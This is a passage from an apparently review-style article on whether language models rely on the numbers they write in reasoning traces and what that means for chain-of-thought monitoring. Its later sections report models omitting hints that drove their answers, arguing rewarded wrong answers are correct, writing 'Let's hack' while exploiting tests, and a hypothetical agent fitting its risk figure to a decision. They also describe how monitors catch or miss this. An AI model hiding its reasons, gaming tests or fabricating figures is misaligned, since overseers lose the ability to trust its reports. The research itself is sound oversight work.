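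The table also shows that order matters once other cues are gone. With the letters masked and the question removed, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 54.0%, even though the trace still contained the answer. No words remained to label the answer, so the model had presumably been finding it partly by its position near the end. With the answer masked as well, shuffling lowered accuracy from 18.8% to 3.6%, about the same as with no trace. Chen and colleagues' description of the trace as an unordered set of constraints therefore fits only when the words or the question show what the numbers are for.

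In a last test, the researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. GPT-OSS still scored 91.3%. With the lines shuffled as well, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 86.3%. The model evidently doesn't just choose the most frequent candidate answer.

However, 123 is easy to reject, since it was the same in every problem and no calculation led to it. The true answer also remained in the text, whereas in Garcia's experiments the false line replaced the true one. The result is therefore compatible with Garcia's finding that smaller models often followed a false answer.

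### Order while the model is writing

Chen and colleagues suggest that if a model can read its steps in any order, it might also be able to write them in parallel. They acknowledge that they tested only answer extraction, and inferring parallel writing from that is a large leap.

The model writes its final answer after the whole trace, so it can attend to every line, regardless of order. But when it writes the 252 in "84 × 3 = 252", it can attend only to what comes before. If that line came before "14 × 6 = 84", the model would have to work out the 84 without having written it. A strong model could do that for one small product, but probably not for the thirtieth step of a long calculation.

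The earlier experiments on unfinished traces suggest the same thing. Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B took each new digit mainly from the calculation immediately before it, and Garcia's models could answer most problems only after several steps. Some steps can be swapped without harm, such as two subtotals that the model later adds. Chen and colleagues shuffled only complete traces, so their experiment doesn't show how much order matters while the model is writing. To test that, an experimenter would have to shuffle the first half of a trace and let the model write the second half.

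### Which part of the trace matters most

Two studies from 2026 tried to locate the useful part of a trace, and at first sight they put it in different places.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered one step at a time, for instance by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32. They deleted everything after the altered step and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. Their measure starts from the margin $LD$, which is how far the network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the best alternative, adjusted for how widely the model's scores usually vary:

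$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

A value of 100 means that the margin disappeared, and a negative value means that it grew. They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks: GSM8K word problems, bracket matching, and a logic task called PrOntoQA. On GSM8K, the average was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1, and 61.5 for Gemma 2. On the logic task, Gemma's average was −52.5, so it favoured the right answer more strongly after the change.

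They call the step with the largest effect the "reasoning horizon" and report that it falls 70% to 85% of the way through a trace. They argue that later steps contribute little and could be cut.

| Task | Steps | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

The table doesn't support such a regular pattern. Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic task, the horizon is the last step, so no decline follows it.

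The deletions also make the scores hard to interpret. When the researchers alter step 3 of 8, the model loses steps 4 to 8, including the one that would have contained the answer. A high score may therefore come from the missing steps rather than the wrong number. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough.

Another weakness, specific to numbers, is that the GSM8K score used only the first token of the answer. For a model that writes one digit per token, such as Gemma 2, that token is the first digit. An error that changed the answer from 202 to 208 could leave the score almost unchanged.

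Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems with a trace and saved the vectors at every token. Then they told the model to answer the same problem without showing steps, replaced the vector at the last position with one from the trace, and let the model continue. Without a patch, Llama solved 8.7% of the problems under this instruction and Qwen solved 19.8%.

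For more than 99% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, but each problem allowed a great many attempts, one for every token in about half of the layers. The average success rates are more useful:

| Source of the vector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the trace | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% |
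| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers entering a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

Vectors from early tokens worked best, and vectors from verbs worked much better than vectors from the numbers in calculations. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the information useful for solving the problem is concentrated early in the trace and in its language.

Much of this has a simpler explanation. Because the question is still in the prompt, a patch may only need to make the model write out its steps despite the instruction, rather than supply the solution. In Llama, vectors from the first quarter of a trace prompted a full written solution 21.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the last quarter. These written solutions were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for bare answers. A vector from the start of a trace, where the model is about to reason,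 might well have this effect even if it encodes none of the later results.

That can't be the whole explanation, because even among full solutions, those started by early vectors were correct more often (67.1% versus 55.9%). Patching in vectors from a different problem's trace would show how much of the effect comes from simply making the model more likely to write out steps.

Both studies find that the last part of a trace often adds little, but they disagree about which part is most useful. Ye and colleagues place it in the second half of the trace, and Mehrafarin and colleagues in the first quarter. The difference probably comes from how much the model can write after the intervention. In Ye's experiment it has to answer at once, so the steps nearest the answer matter most. In Mehrafarin's patching experiment it can write up to 400 tokens, so a vector from early in the trace can start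 a whole solution.

One of Mehrafarin and colleagues' own results supports this. When they allowed the model fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter of the trace became the best source of vectors, although they had to try 50 or more locations to find ones that worked. Jia and Mu's finding that early errors propagate more often is also consistent with this, because their models went on to write the remaining steps.

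### Step numbers, list positions and coordinates

Direct tests of whether models use the positions they write are scarce. None of the studies here relabelled items in a model's own list, or moved a coordinate in its trace, to see whether later text followed. A good test would change the label of the fifth item to 6 while a model is writing a numbered list, then let the model continue. If it labelled the next item 7 and gave a total one too high, the count would depend on the written labels. If the total stayed right, the model would be keeping count in another way.

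Ye and colleagues' bracket task comes close to testing this. Its traces include a running count of open brackets, as in "Seen '{', stack depth is 2". The researchers changed some of these counts, for example from 2 to 1, which on average reduced the margin for the right answer by 13% or less. But the models had to say which bracket should close next, and the depth alone doesn't determine that. The models were also poor at the task, and Gemma got every answer wrong.

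Models can keep count without written labels. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 short records, each with a city and a score, in a long passage and asked models how many there were. When told to list up to ten records with plain dashes and then give the total, Qwen3-8B got the whole list and the total right on 297 of 300 passages.

To find out how a model keeps its place, they used traces without numbering and copied vectors from a later item to an earlier one. For example, they put the vectors from the sixth record where the model had just written the fifth. In 24 of 30 trials, Qwen skipped ahead and wrote the seventh record next, and in all 24 it then continued correctly to the eighth. Gemma 4 E4B skipped ahead in 21 of 30.

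Shan and colleagues interpret this as an internal counter. But they acknowledge that the copied vectors also contain the city's name and score, and a model could keep its place by looking up which record follows that city in the passage. Either way, a written "6." may be redundant, so changing it might have no effect even if the model depends on its list.

The models do depend on the list in the trace. When the researchers blanked the vectors of the records in the passage but kept the finished trace, Qwen's total was right 97% of the time, the same as before. Blanking the trace instead lowered this to 1%. For Gemma, blanking the trace lowered accuracy from 70% to 15%.

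Counts that a model writes along the way may matter too. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models a series of letters and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. In the traces they selected for inspection, part of the attention at the final answer went to counts the model had written. They didn't alter the counts, so the attention pattern shows only that the model could have used them.

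The closest test for coordinates used models that process images. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to list the grid coordinates of the objects in an image and then state how many there were. When the researchers supplied correct coordinates and replaced the image with a black one, accuracy changed by less than 2 points. When they deleted one coordinate at a time, accuracy fell by 82 to 94 points. The models evidently counted the entries in the list and didn't use the image to restore the missing one.

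This shows that the number of coordinates matters, but not their values, since moving an object from one square to another doesn't change the count. But the values seem to matter while the model is writing the list. When Alghisi and colleagues trained models to write an X for each object instead of its coordinates, accuracy was 60 to 91 points lower on images with more objects than the training images had. The coordinates probably help a model keep track of which objects it has already listed.

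The models depended on the list much less reliably when the count was unfamiliar. They had trained on images with one to nine objects, and these are the results for ten to eighteen:

| Model | Stated count is right | Number of listed coordinates is right | The two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 19.4% | 80.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.2% | 95.0% | 48.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 72.2% | 92.2% | 77.7% |
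| InternVL3.5 8B | 97.3% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

The smallest model usually listed the right number of objects and then stated a different total.

Much stronger models make the same kind of mistake. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) compared the lists of objects that GPT-6.1 and Sonnet 5.5 wrote with the totals they stated in the same responses. On average, the list lengths were off from the true number by no more than 0.04 objects for either model, while the stated totals were off by 7.78 for GPT-6.1 and 10.48 for Sonnet 5.5. The gap appeared when the model had to summarise a long list covering several types of object.

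These models can presumably count a short list. *The Position Curse* (2026) found that even Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters always gave the right length for lists of up to 20 items in its prompt. With longer lists, a model may estimate the total instead of counting the entries it has just written, so a reader can get a better number by counting them.

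## What models learn from example traces with wrong numbers

The experiments described so far changed a number in a trace that the model then had to continue or take an answer from. Researchers have also put wrong numbers into examples, either the traces they train a model on or the worked solutions they show it in a prompt. These studies test what models learn from such examples rather than whether models use the numbers they write, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that models ignore those numbers.

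Training adjusts a model's parameters so that each token of an example becomes slightly more probable after the tokens before it. When the model later gets the pen-shop question, it no longer has the example in its context, so it writes a new trace with its own numbers. A model trained on an example containing "14 × 6 = 87" may learn to write out the multiplication as a separate step and still write 84. An example in a prompt stays in the context, but it usually concerns a different problem, so its numbers aren't part of the new calculation.

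### Random digits in the training examples

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces from mathematics problems that another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had solved correctly. In some versions of the training set, they replaced a share of the digits with random ones, which can produce lines such as "1+1=3". In others, they kept the digits but shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other traces. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

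| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| 20% of digits random | 64.5% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps replaced | 52.0% |

A model trained on traces with 70% of the digits randomized scored only 4.3 points lower than one trained on correct traces. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn the structure of long reasoning from such examples, and that the content of individual steps matters little. However, models trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of their responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

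The 4.3-point loss from the random digits is more than a third of the gain from training on correct traces. Qwen scored 54.2% before this training, and correct traces added 12.1 points while corrupted ones added 7.8. (The paper's table of results gives 56.7% for the untrained model, but its four scores average 54.2%.) Small differences in the table mean little, because one of the four tests has only 30 problems, and one problem on it moves the average by 0.8 points.

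The sudden collapse between 70% and 100% has a fairly simple explanation. One random replacement in ten happens to restore the original digit, so with 70% of digits replaced, the chance of finding the right digit at any position is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$$

Each of the nine wrong digits appears there only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly and always writes the most likely digit will write the correct one. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the examples teach the model to write random digits. The random digits presumably included those in the final answers, so the 2.7% doesn't show whether the model failed because its steps were wrong or because it had learned to give random answers.

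### Errors that carry through to later lines

Replacing a digit in a trace at random doesn't change the lines after it. In a pen-shop example, the 84 might become 87 while the next line still reads "84 × 3 = 252". Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, call this static noise. They contrast it with dynamic noise, where the error carries forward and the next line becomes "87 × 3 = 261". They trained models on traces of simple algorithms and found that the models tolerated a lot of static noise but struggled with lower levels of dynamic noise.

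Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found something similar with word problems. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K solutions with errors carried through to the end. In one solution, 6 × 2 becomes 10.41722, which is then multiplied by 3/2 to give a final answer of 15.626 instead of 18. The share of problems the model got right at least once in two attempts fell from 43.61% after training on correct solutions to 13.80% when every solution had a fault. The 13.80% is an average over several kinds of fault, including some where only the final answer was wrong.

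Further training removed almost all of the damage. Misra and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem several times and training makes its successful attempts more probable. Afterwards, accuracy was about 60% whatever the quality of the earlier examples. In one case, they first trained the model on eight false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, laid out as short traces. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy was 69.30%, compared with 60.71% for the model that began with correct GSM8K solutions and 35.00% for one that began with no examples. The false sums taught the model a layout, since eight of them can't have taught it arithmetic, and rewarding right answers produced the rest of the improvement.

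Traces with naturally occurring errors do much less harm than Misra's. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained models only on the attempts with wrong answers. These models reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained only on the attempts with right answers. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they had been trained on, so they hadn't simply memorised the wrong answers. But most of the numbers in such a trace may be right, because one error is enough to make the answer wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) makes this point about its own finding that model-written traces with wrong answers can be better training material than correct human solutions.

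### Traces that belong to other problems

A more drastic test is to give each training problem a trace from a different one. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, did this with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The model had to find a path from a start cell to a goal. Its training traces were logs of A\*, a standard search algorithm, which always explores next the cell with the smallest value of

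$$f = g + h, \qquad h = |x - x_{goal}| + |y - y_{goal}|$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ the fewest steps that could remain. The log records each cell's coordinates and both costs, so it consists largely of numbers, and a program can check every line.

The researchers trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One version of the data had no traces, one had the correct traces, and one had the traces swapped between mazes. They later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, which already had general training, using 50,000 mazes and logs written in sentences. The training data for all the models in the table used the same type of maze and included no depth-first mazes.

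| Traces in training | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, depth-first mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, depth-first mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small model was about as accurate when trained on swapped traces as when trained on correct ones, although after training on swapped traces, none of the traces it wrote were valid for its maze. With another style of maze, training on swapped traces led to much higher accuracy than training on correct ones (89.1% against 56.2%). Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

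Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces improve accuracy because they are consistent in form, not because of what they mean to a human reader. They claim only that traces needn't be meaningful, not that they never are. They consider it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that traces correspond to the model's internal computation.

The swapped-trace models seem not to use the meaning of their numbers, but their training made those numbers useless. A log from another maze contains no information about the path in this one, so the model can reduce its errors only by working from the maze itself. A model trained on correct logs can use them, so its answers may get worse when it makes a mistake in a log it writes. That could explain part of its lower scores.

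The Qwen3-8B results also support a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw when they call them largely consistent with the small models' results. On four of the five maze types tested, the model did slightly or much worse with swapped traces than with no traces, and on the fifth both versions solved fewer than 1% of the mazes. On depth-first mazes, correct traces added 21 points and swapped traces added nothing.

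### The same test with arithmetic

A team with some of the same members repeated the swap on word problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a generator of school-style problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. All its arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16. They trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations. They also tried traces in which they turned the opening sentences into a jumble of tokens and left the rest intact.

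| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 30% of sentences jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The 81.7% resembles the maze result, but here the model did better with no trace. Short problems, which the model could solve directly, dominate that average. At 15 operations, with swapped traces, it scored barely above the 15% it would get by always answering zero. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes differed in layout without needing a longer computation, whereas each extra operation in iGSM adds a step that depends on earlier ones. This agrees with the corruption experiments, in which models depended most on written numbers when they couldn't easily solve the problem without them.

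The jumbled traces as a whole would fail any validity check, but they were much more useful than no trace. Their later sentences still contained the right values, and writing those values evidently helped the model.

### Wrong values in a prompt

Earlier research on prompts reached a similar result. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) cites two 2022 studies, one by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh and one by Wang and colleagues, which found that worked examples helped models about as much when the reasoning in them was wrong as when it was right. According to Puduppully and colleagues, Wang's result held as long as the steps were relevant and in a sensible order. The finding isn't universal, since Havrilla and Iyer found that models learning from examples in a prompt were more sensitive to static noise than models they had trained.

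Prabhakar and colleagues then compared wrong values in an example with missing values in the model's own trace. The task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". In the prompt, they showed GPT-4 one word decoded letter by letter and asked it to decode another in the same way.

One test replaced the letters in the example's steps with random ones, so that f, g, n and l became w, a, b and i, but the example still ended in "stay". In another, the prompt described a shift of 13 but the example used 14. One version spelled out the calculation, as in (6 − 14) mod 26 = 18, which is correct arithmetic for the wrong shift. GPT-4 decoded about as well as it did with a correct example.

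In the other half of the experiment, they told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one version, they also asked it to think about the right letter without writing it down. Accuracy fell from an average of 32% when GPT-4 wrote the letters out to about the level of a prompt with no steps, which was zero for most shifts. GPT-4 often guessed words connected with codes and computers, such as "encryption" or "Javascript".

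So on the same task, the same model hardly needed correct values in the example but could do almost nothing without writing values in its own trace. Most of these values were letters, and a current model could probably decode more without writing them. GPT-4's answers also didn't always match the letters it wrote. When the answer was a common word and the shift was 13, it wrote at least one wrong letter and still gave the right word in 55 of 100 cases, much as a reader might correct "staz" to "stay". This happened in 19 cases for nonsense strings. Wrong numbers are harder to correct this way, because 202 doesn't look more like a real answer than 212 does.

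### Do these models ignore their own numbers?

The shift-cipher study directly shows that a model can use the numbers it writes even if wrong numbers in its example traces did no harm. Similarly, a student who knows the multiplication table could learn long multiplication from a book full of misprints, and would then depend on every carried digit. The small multiplication models usually followed an altered carry, which shows that training on traces can produce this kind of dependence.

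A better test is to look at the traces the model writes after training. If they contain wrong numbers but the answers are still right, as with the swapped mazes, the model is getting its answers some other way. If the numbers are mostly right, the errors in the training examples aren't evidence either way about whether the model uses the numbers it writes. For Li's model, trained on examples with 70% random digits, the accuracy of the digits in its own traces would be more informative than its test scores.

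Training on static noise might even teach a model to ignore the numbers it writes, though people take the results as evidence that it already did. In Li's examples, the surviving digits match the original calculation, not the corrupted digits before them. A model that often sees "14 × 6 = 87" followed by "84 × 3 = 252" could learn that a wrong number shouldn't change the next line. Corrupting numbers in the model's traces before and after this training, and comparing the effects, would detect this.

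A model can write an invalid trace and still use its numbers to reach the right answer. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the right answers from Puduppully's correctly trained model came with an invalid trace. Nearly half of those traces were malformed. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity. The mistake left the value unchanged in 234 of these, and in 119 the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero, so the written numbers still led to the right answer in 94% of the 377.

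### An objection to random edits

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *KisMATH*, object that changing numbers at random ignores how the numbers in a trace depend on one another. An edit may hit a number that nothing else uses, or create an error that the model can correct from the surrounding text, as Tan observed. They therefore consider such edits weak evidence about what traces do. The objection also applies to Li's study, which they cite. A further problem is that Li's study never altered the trace the model was using.

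They instead map the dependencies first. A program extracts every mathematical expression from a trace and works backwards from the answer, linking each expression to earlier ones that share a part with it. In the pen-shop trace, one path would run from the 14 in the question through 84 and 252 to 202. They built these graphs for 1,671 problems from GSM8K and two harder collections, MATH500 and AIME, using traces written by OpenAI's o3.

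They then gave the traces to 15 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and blocked attention to the expressions in the graph, which removes numbers without putting false ones in their place. They measured the models' uncertainty about the first token of the answer by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v)\log P(v)$$

This measure of uncertainty is zero when the model is certain. On GSM8K, it rose in every model, for example from 0.0002 to 0.91 in Llama 3.3 70B. Blocking a single path from question to answer also raised it significantly.

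To compare numbers with words, Saha and colleagues blocked either the expressions or everything else. On GSM8K, blocking the expressions changed the first token of the answer 70.9% of the time, while blocking the other text changed it 10.3% of the time. On MATH500 and AIME, most models showed no significant difference between the two, perhaps because the words in harder solutions explain how the expressions relate.

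Saha and colleagues conclude that the expressions causally contribute to the answer, which they regard as a necessary condition for reasoning. But their graphs include the last expression in the trace, which usually contains the answer. Blocking every expression therefore hides the answer, 202, as well as the intermediate values, 84 and 252. Models often copy a stated result, so the 70.9% may come largely from copying the answer. The models were also reading o3's traces rather than their own. A much more direct test of the intermediate values would use traces each model wrote itself, block only the expressions that come before the answer first appears, and let the model continue from that point.

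## What this means for checking AI systems by their quantitative reasoning

People can check an AI system by reading its reasoning trace and judging whether its answer or action is sound. Other models now do much of this reading for them, because AI agents write far more than people could read.

Large AI laboratories routinely monitor their models' reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of full trajectories, including reasoning traces, among the safeguards on the company's own use of the model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a longer OpenAI safety report, the monitor also covers the model's inputs, tool calls and outputs, and alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI is extending similar monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools.

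Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor other Claude models in its main offline monitoring pipeline, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic included "limited opaque reasoning" among its claims, so its safety argument depends partly on how little its models can work out without writing it down. Outside evaluators also want to see reasoning traces. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible.

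Many researchers also treat a trace as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Why a trace is worth reading

Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace can help an overseer even if it is not a complete record. Models that exploit a flaw in a test, or follow a malicious instruction on a website, often write that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". They add that when a task is hard enough to need a trace, people can by default understand the trace.

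They also call this opportunity fragile. When developers train reasoning models by rewarding right answers, the traces may drift away from readable language. Rewarding good-looking traces could make them a worse guide to how the model decides. New designs might let a model reason at length in its vectors without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues also say that if a task doesn't require a written trace, a harmless-looking one isn't strong evidence that the model is safe.

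An overseer learns more from a trace with numerical errors than from one without them. A false sum or a limit that nobody set gives the overseer something to investigate, whether or not the model used it to reach its decision. If every line is correct, the overseer still doesn't know whether the model relied on those lines.

### An invented risk estimate

In a hypothetical example, an agent maintains a company's database, and its instructions forbid any action with more than a 1% chance of destroying customer records. Before running a clean-up script, it writes "0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, below the limit of 0.01, so proceed." Here, 0.02 is the chance that the script fails, and 0.1 is the chance that a failure destroys records.

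An overseer could ask four things about this line, and no single method answers them all:

| Question | Reading the trace | Recomputing | Altering the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are 0.02 and 0.1 right? | Only if the trace gives a source to look up | No | No |
| Does 0.02 × 0.1 equal 0.002? | Yes, for a sum this short | Yes | No |
| Does "proceed" follow from 0.002? | Mostly | Only that 0.002 is less than 0.01 | No |
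| Did the decision depend on the 0.002? | No | No | Partly |

The inputs are the weakest point, because multiplying two guesses correctly still gives a guess. The overseer has to find out where the 0.02 came from, perhaps by looking at the script's past failures. It helps to work out how wrong the number could be without changing the decision. If the 0.1 is right, the product reaches the limit at a failure rate of

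$$\frac{0.01}{0.1} = 0.1$$

so the true rate would have to be five times the agent's figure. If past runs put it between 1% and 4%, the exact value doesn't matter here. If the model made the 0.02 up, an error of that size is quite possible.

Whether the conclusion follows also depends on what the numbers mean. The product is right only if 0.1 is the chance of losing records once the script has already failed. The limit might also apply to a whole day instead of a single run. The chance of at least one loss in $n$ independent runs is

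$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^n$$

which is 0.00996 for five runs and 0.0119 for six. The sixth run of the day would take the agent over the limit, although its written sum would be just as correct as it was for the first run.

To test whether the decision depended on the 0.002, an experimenter has to change it to a number above the limit. Changing it to 0.003 isn't enough, because the agent should still proceed. A change to 0.02 would cross the limit but leave a visibly false equation, "0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02", and models often give less weight to a number that looks wrong.

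Lowering the limit in the agent's instructions from 0.01 to 0.001 avoids that problem. The calculation is still correct, and an agent that decides by comparing 0.002 with the limit should now stop. If it proceeds anyway, it didn't decide by that comparison. If it now puts the failure rate at 0.005 and arrives at 0.0005, it has probably chosen the failure rate to fit its decision, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backwards to a cosine of 0.8. This test can't show whether the agent used the written 0.002 or the same product computed silently. But an overseer here mostly needs to know whether the decision responds to the risk, which the test does address.

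### Hints that models leave out

A correct calculation in a reasoning trace may have had nothing to do with the answer. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 on multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in its trace only 25% of the time and R1 39%. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41% and 19%.

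The traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often argued that the wrong answer was right. An overseer who checked such an argument line by line would learn almost nothing about where the answer came from.

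Anthropic acknowledges in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that its questions weren't hard enough to require a trace. One reader on the forum LessWrong made this the main objection to the paper. The reader argued that a model can pick up an obvious hint within one forward pass, but a plan to deceive its developers would probably take many steps, and the model would have to write some of them down.

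In studies of this kind, it is also hard to show that the hint caused the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a model that gives the expected answer after an intervention might have given it anyway.

### Clues that take work to use

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) addresses both objections. To see how often a model changes its answer by chance, METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the same multiple-choice questions without hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. METR therefore switched to 199 hard mathematics problems whose answers are positive integers, which a model is unlikely to guess. For each model, it kept only the problems the model failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

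METR wrote 131 clues. Some state the answer outright, and others require a calculation. One is a note in a code repository that gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056.

To find out whether a model needed its trace to understand a clue, METR had it answer many variations of the clue immediately. If the model's estimated probability of answering correctly was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring a trace. By this measure, none of the three clues that METR copied from Anthropic's experiment required a trace for any model it tested.

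Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B produced 21,272 reasoning traces for clues that the models needed a trace to work out. METR found only three traces that plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioned using it, and it suspects that those three may be labelling errors.

This standard is looser than Anthropic's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it had to multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. The trace gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes because it shows the whole calculation. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, the models often failed to mention it, even when the clue was complex. The looser standard is arguably the relevant one for checking quantitative reasoning, though a false source would matter a great deal for an input like the database agent's 0.02.

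METR also tested whether an overseer could detect the use of a clue without seeing the clue. OpenAI's o3 read the problem, the trace and the answer, and judged whether the model had really solved the problem. It caught 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It caught about 99% even for clues that the models could understand without a trace, so an overseer can often tell from a trace that something is wrong, even when the trace leaves out the clue.

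A detector with these rates would still raise many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If a share $p$ of traces used a clue, the share of alarms that were correct would be

$$\frac{0.993\,p}{0.993\,p + 0.038\,(1-p)}$$

If one trace in a thousand is such a trace, only about 2.5% of alarms would be real, with some 38 false alarms for each real one. The rates may also be too favorable, because METR's prompts pushed the models hard to use the clues, which sometimes made the traces look odd, and the problems in the comparison group were easier. METR says it didn't design the study to show that traces support confident conclusions in real use.

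Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This can be reconciled with METR's result because Anthropic's hints were still easy to use on the harder questions, whereas METR made the clue itself harder. The difficulty that matters is that of the reasoning the overseer hopes to see. For example, the database agent might proceed because the user seems to be in a hurry, which takes hardly any reasoning to recognise. The agent could then leave that reason out of the trace even if the risk calculation beside it were long and hard.

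METR's argument also concerns the trace as a whole. If a model can't work out a clue without writing, it must be using something in its trace, but not necessarily every number. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also assumes that hard tasks make the trace a necessary part of the computation. It proposes having an ordinary language model score traces for legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. These scores are easy to obtain, but the pen-shop trace would do well on both even if the model had reached 202 without it.

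### Current models need their traces less

The argument from difficulty covers fewer tasks as models become able to do more without writing. In the AI Security Institute's tests for OpenAI's system card, Astra without a trace could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, the equivalent time was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Even so, Astra could very likely do the pen-shop sum or the database agent's multiplication without writing anything.

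OpenAI also tested how much a monitor can learn from Astra's traces. Astra performed a task, and the monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. In one group of tests, the task could be solved in only a few ways, such as a problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor had to identify the steps Astra took. For most trace lengths, the monitor did worse with Astra's traces than with GPT-5.6 Sol's own, averaged over all the tests.

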